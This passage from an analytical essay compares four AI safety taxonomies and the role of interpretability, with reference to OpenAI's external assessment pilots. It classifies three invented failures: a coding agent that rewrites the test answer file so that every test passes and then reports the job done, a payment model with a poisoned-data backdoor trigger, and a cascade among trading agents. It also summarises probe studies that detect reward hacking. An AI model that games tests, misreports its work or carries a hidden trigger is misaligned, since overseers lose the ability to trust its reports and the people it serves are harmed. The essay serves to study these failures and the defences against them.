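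That is a fair description, and it makes Goodfire's role closer to an enabler's than an inspector's, because it helps the developer build a safer model but doesn't give outsiders an independent verdict. Its independence would be questionable anyway. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI had considered buying the company, which Anthropic backs. If OpenAI trains models on what Goodfire's tools find, the tools may become less reliable for checking those models later.

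Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week assurance review, beginning in early December, of the tests OpenAI uses to look for deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Transluce's staff can use several models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and can read the models' raw chains of thought, as well as transcripts and safety-case documents. The published terms don't mention activations or weights. Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI approves Transluce's staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about unreleased models, though the full report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

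The other two assessors also do assurance work. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says its team of six will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert human control, and whether the reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable. Both assessments depend heavily on what models do and write. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the arrangements much more restrictive than the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

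At OpenAI, the assessor that studies models' internals works mainly for the developer, while the assessors assigned to reach independent conclusions rely mostly on behaviour, records and written reasoning.

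## Three failures classified under all four schemes

Goodfire and the other assessors at OpenAI will look for several kinds of failure, which the four schemes would classify differently. Three invented cases illustrate the differences.

A company asks a coding agent to write a program that tidies customer addresses. The tests compare the program's output with a file of correct answers, but the agent has permission to change that file. The agent replaces the correct answers with its program's output, every test passes, and it reports that the job is done. A probe on the agent's activations raises a warning.

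A bank uses a model to screen payments for fraud. A criminal planted doctored examples on a website where the developer collected training data. The model works normally unless a payment's reference contains a certain odd phrase, in which case it approves the payment regardless of any signs of fraud.

Eight trading firms each run an agent that sells when prices fall, to limit the firm's losses. One afternoon a small fall makes all eight sell, which pushes prices down further, and the market crashes even though every agent worked as its firm designed it to.

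The table classifies each failure and the transparency tool most likely to help with it. A question mark means the scheme's definitions leave real doubt.

| | 2016 | 2018 | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Coding agent** | Reward hacking | Specification | Alignment (proxy gaming) | Misalignment or mistake (?) |
| Tool: probe on activations | Outside the five | Assurance | Monitoring | Enabler |
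| **Payment model** | Outside the five (security) | Specification or robustness (?) | Monitoring (backdoors) | Misalignment and misuse (?) |
| Tool: search for triggers and poisoned data | Outside the five | Assurance | Monitoring | Enabler |
| **Trading agents** | Side effects (?) | Robustness (?) | Robustness (rare, extreme events) | Structural risk (?) |
| Tool: record of all firms' orders | Outside the five (?) | Assurance (?) | Monitoring or systemic safety (?) | Outside the technical plan |

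### The coding agent

Under the 2016 scheme the exploit is reward hacking, because the agent meets the formal objective in a way that defeats its purpose. Amodei and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a game-playing agent tampers with the sensor that counts its points. The classification is slightly less certain if the company bought the agent already trained, because the company's tests then played no part in training and the agent's tendency to cheat must come from some earlier reward.

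Under the 2018 scheme, this failure is a specification problem. Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate that class with a robot vacuum that earns reward for collecting dirt, so it punctures its own bag and collects the same dirt forever. The gridworlds paper by Krakovna, Ortega and colleagues (2017) gives a more precise test. Each of its simulated environments has a performance function, hidden from the agent, that measures what the designer wants. If this function matches the reward the agent sees, any safety problem is one of robustness. If it doesn't, the problem is one of specification. The company's agent sees only whether the tests pass, but the company wants a program that works, so the two don't match.

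Hendrycks and colleagues would call the exploit proxy gaming, which they put under alignment. One of their examples is an agent in a boat-racing game that scored highly by going the wrong way, catching fire and hitting other boats. The coding agent also told the company that the job was done. If it believed otherwise, that is a failure of honesty, and in 2021 they put honest outputs under monitoring, so the incident would fall into two of their four areas.

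The probe is easier to classify. Because it inspects a running system, it falls under assurance in the 2018 scheme and monitoring in the 2021 scheme. In the 2025 scheme it counts as interpretability, which is an enabler, and DeepMind also calls this use of interpretability monitoring. In the 2016 scheme it belongs with transparency, which is outside the five problems.

In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained probes of this kind on Qwen3-8B, a small model with public weights, while it solved programming problems. Their prompts encouraged cheating because under a neutral prompt the model took shortcuts in only 0.9% of 4,000 attempts. They combined the probes with simple features of the finished code and tests. Given one cheating and one honest attempt at the same problem, the combined monitor scored the cheating attempt higher about 99.7% of the time.

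They also used scores from the activations as a penalty in training. With strong penalties, the share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 82–91% to 1–5%, and the detectors stayed accurate as the model changed. This is encouraging, given the worry that training against a tool ruins it, but the result comes from one small model. It also makes the probe harder to classify, because "assurance" doesn't describe well a tool that shapes a model during training instead of inspecting a finished system.

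### What the agent knew

The 2025 scheme is harder to apply to the exploit itself, because it separates misalignment from mistakes by what the system knows. If the agent read the test code, noticed that it could change the answer file, and changed it, the exploit is misalignment. It is a mistake if the agent never opened the test code and happened to give its program's output file the same name as the answer file. In both cases the same file changes, the same tests pass, and the agent sends the company the same report.

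Reward hacking in the 2016 sense doesn't require the system to know anything, so a failure can be classified as reward hacking without establishing what the system knew. Amodei and colleagues give the example of an electronic circuit that an evolutionary algorithm was supposed to turn into a timekeeper. The circuit instead became a radio that picked up the regular signals of a nearby computer.

It seems, then, that an investigator can't classify this failure under the 2025 scheme without evidence about the agent's internals. If so, people would need interpretability both to identify the kind of risk they faced and to defend against it.

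A probe learns whatever its labels record, so not every probe provides this evidence. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) describes two versions of a model, one trained on examples of reward hacking and the other on ordinary instructions. A classifier that compares their activations may partly be detecting which version is running. Jiang and colleagues used a second model to label individual attempts by examining the final code and tests. They counted a shortcut even if it failed, as when an agent deletes one test and then fails another. Their probes therefore detect what the agent is doing, which is much the same whether it overwrites a file by accident or on purpose.

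*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) comes closer. It uses separate probes for whether the model represents a solution as correct, whether it expects the flawed evaluator to accept it, and whether it is reasoning about an exploit. The model assesses fixed solutions that somebody else chose, so the probes can't succeed merely by detecting an exploit the model is writing. If a model represents a solution as wrong and also expects it to pass, it knows about the flaw in something like the ordinary sense. But this shows what the model can work out when asked, which may differ from what it considered while doing the task.

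Shah and colleagues use "know" broadly, however, to include information in the training process. They divide the "intrinsic reasons" that make harmful behaviour misaligned into flawed cognition, such as a bad goal, and incorrect inputs to training, such as bad data or a bad reward. If the developer trained the agent on tests with writable answer files, the reward was wrong, and anyone who reads the training records can establish that. Even if the agent learned to overwrite such files without representing why doing so was rewarded, it would still be misaligned, just as a person can act on a bias without being aware of it.

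A mistake has to come from an extrinsic reason, meaning that the system lacked a fact about the outside world. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI system that jokes about death to a user without knowing that the user is at a funeral. For the coding agent, the missing fact would be the name of the answer file. The best way to show that the agent lacked this fact is to check which files it had opened, which again involves no probe. A probe that finds no trace of the name would be weaker evidence, because the probe may have missed it.

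The company could also distinguish the two versions with a behavioural experiment, by renaming the answer file and running the task again. An agent that overwrote the file by coincidence would leave the renamed file alone, while one that was looking for it would find it under the new name. If the agent overwrites the renamed file in 60 of 100 runs, coincidence is an implausible explanation.

So the boundary between mistakes and misalignment does depend on what information the model has, but interpretability is only one way to find that out, and often not the easiest. It matters most when the records are missing, when the model may detect that the rerun is an investigation, or when the aim is to establish what happened in one particular run. The broad definition of misalignment makes the boundary easier to apply, but it also includes many failures that people would ordinarily call mistakes.

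### The payment model

The bank's model fits the five problems of 2016 poorly. Amodei and colleagues mention attacks on machine-learning systems under security, which they set aside as a related topic, along with transparency. A footnote distinguishes security from abuse, in which the attacker controls the system and uses it to attack others.

One of the three causes of accidents in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" covers "poorly curated training data". The backdoor arguably belongs there, since a developer who collects doctored examples has curated badly. But it doesn't fit either of the problems listed under that cause, safe exploration and distributional shift. The model wasn't exploring, and it didn't meet a distributional shift in the usual sense, because it learned the behavior from training examples that contained the trigger phrase.

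The same fact makes this failure hard to classify under the 2018 scheme. Krakovna and colleagues list adversaries under robustness, which CSET defines as staying within safe limits even in unfamiliar settings, but the phrase is familiar to the model. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety: Specification in Machine Learning* treats fitting a set of labelled images as a proxy for classifying any image correctly. If labelled examples are part of how a designer specifies a task, a criminal who adds false ones has changed the specification. I think specification is therefore the better label, but one could reply that the attack is itself the disturbance a robust system should withstand.

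The 2021 scheme explicitly lists this failure, placing backdoors under monitoring. Because a backdoor is introduced during training, Hendrycks and colleagues separate it from inputs crafted to fool a finished model, which they place under robustness.

Under the 2025 scheme, bad training data is an intrinsic reason, so the failure is misalignment. This is odd, because Shah and colleagues say the adversary in misalignment is the AI, and here it is a criminal. If he sends the payment himself, he is also a user. Their definition of misuse covers users who modify a system to cause harm as well as those who ask it to, so the case is probably both misuse and misalignment. For such cases, they advise combining the defences against each risk. The bank would then restrict and monitor its users, and the developer would look for the fault in the model.

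The probe that caught the coding agent would be little help here. It detects signs of misbehaviour in progress, and the payment model doesn't misbehave until the phrase appears. Shah and colleagues write that examining the model is enough to assess misalignment "for specific inputs", but here nobody knows the input. Inspectors need a tool that searches for inputs with unusual effects, or one that finds doctored examples in the training data. Such a tool goes into the same classes as the probe, although it has a different method and purpose.

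### The trading agents

A little arithmetic shows why inspecting one agent may reveal nothing wrong. Suppose that after every 1% fall in price, each agent sells enough to push the price down by another 0.15%. With $n$ agents, each fall causes a further fall $r = 0.15n$ times as large. If $r$ is less than 1, an initial fall of 1% grows to

$$1 + r + r^2 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

per cent. One agent turns it into about 1.2%, and five agents turn it into 4%. With eight agents $r$ is 1.2, so each fall is larger than the one before and prices keep dropping until somebody stops trading. An inspector who understood one agent perfectly would find the same 0.15 every time. The danger depends on how many similar agents are in the market, and that information isn't in any of them.

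The crash resembles a negative side effect in the 2016 sense, since each agent's objective covers only its firm's profits. Amodei and colleagues say that people really want to avoid negative externalities, meaning harm to others. But the test they suggest, comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, fails here. If one of the eight agents had done nothing, $r$ would have been 1.05 and the market would still have crashed, so no agent would count as responsible.

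The 2018 definitions assume one system with a designer. Each trading agent meets its design specification and limits its firm's losses when prices fall, so no agent has failed. The market as a whole left safe limits after a small disturbance, which sounds like a lack of robustness, but nobody wrote a specification for the market.

Hendrycks and colleagues give the clearest answer because their section on rare, extreme events begins with a real case, the Flash Crash of 2010. Automated trading systems overreacted to unusual conditions, created a feedback loop and wiped out a trillion dollars of stock value within minutes. The agents in the invented case didn't overreact by their firms' standards, though, so that crash could also be classified under unintended consequences, which covers outcomes that neither the people who set a goal nor the agent pursuing it intended.

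The 2025 scheme has a class for harm from interactions between agents, but its two descriptions of structural risks support different classifications. Under one, a risk is structural if changing a single person or system would not have been enough to prevent the harm. With eight firms, the crash meets this condition. With seven, it arguably doesn't, because removing any one agent would bring $r$ down to 0.9 and limit the fall to 10%. An automatic halt at the exchange might also have stopped the crash, and that is arguably a change to one system.

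Shah and colleagues also say that the causes of structural risks act slowly enough to leave plenty of time to respond, but a market can crash in minutes. The best argument for calling the crash structural is that its cause was slow, since the firms adopted similar agents over months or years. "Mistake" fits worse, because no single agent's short series of outputs caused the harm. The crash would also have to be extraordinarily bad to fall within the paper's scope.

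Shah and colleagues write that for misuse, mistakes and structural risks, people have to look beyond the model itself and examine the wider setting in which a system operates. Here, the useful form of transparency would be a record of orders from all the firms, or a simulation that runs their agents together. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025) has separate headings for monitoring AI systems and monitoring the AI ecosystem, and either tool would belong under the second.

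Interpretability could reveal how strongly an agent reacts to falling prices, if the agent learned its rule instead of following one that a programmer wrote. But its firm could learn the same thing by testing it on simulated price falls. It is harder to add up the reactions of eight competitors that keep their strategies secret. A regulator might be able to do this, so interpretability could count as systemic safety under the 2021 scheme. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that auditing tools for regulators could become part of that area.

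### Methods in a list of problems

The table contains twelve pairs of a failure and a tool. The failure and the tool belong to the same named class in only one pair, the backdoor under the 2021 scheme. This follows from what each scheme sorts.

| Scheme | Sorting question | Classes | Place of transparency | Job given to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Where did the process go wrong? | Side effects, reward hacking, scalable oversight, safe exploration, distributional shift | A related topic outside the five | To help people understand what complicated systems are doing |
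| 2018 | What does a safe system need? | Specification, robustness, assurance | Assurance, under monitoring | To let people inspect a system and predict its behaviour |
| 2021 | What should researchers work on? | Robustness, monitoring, alignment, systemic safety | Mostly monitoring, without an entry of its own | To find hidden functions and make outputs reflect what a model knows |
| 2025 | Who, if anyone, intends or knows about the harm? | Misuse, misalignment, mistakes, structural risks | An enabler outside the four areas | To strengthen oversight, monitoring and other defences |

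If somebody added "lack of transparency" to the 2016 or 2025 list, all three failures would belong under it. The company couldn't see what the coding agent was doing, the payment model's developer didn't know about the phrase, and in the trading case no firm could see the others' plans. Almost any failure that surprises people involves something they couldn't see, so the class wouldn't help anyone sort failures. It would also draw attention away from differences that matter, such as whether to repair a test, a dataset or a market.

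The alternative is to put each transparency method under the problem it helps with most. This makes a general method look weaker than it is. Suppose five problems each cause 20 units of harm a year, and each has its own specialised remedy that removes 40% of it, or 8 units. A general method that removes 10% of the harm from every problem saves

$$5 \times 0.1 \times 20 = 10$$

units in total. That is more than any one of the specialised remedies saves, yet the general method would come second under all five headings.

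A grid avoids both difficulties, because a method can have a mark in several columns. In their appendix, Hendrycks and colleagues include a grid of their twelve problems against five kinds of hazard, such as deception and rare events. Anomaly detection helps with all five, the search for hidden functions with four, and value learning with only one. Methods of inspection tend to have more marks in the grid than defects in a system's goals. In the paper's main list, each topic still has a single place.

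Failures, like methods, can change category when the sorting question changes. The payment model's backdoor is outside the list in 2016, a disputed case in 2018, a monitoring problem in 2021 and a form of misalignment in 2025. Its classification changes at least as much as interpretability's, even though the failure is the same each time.
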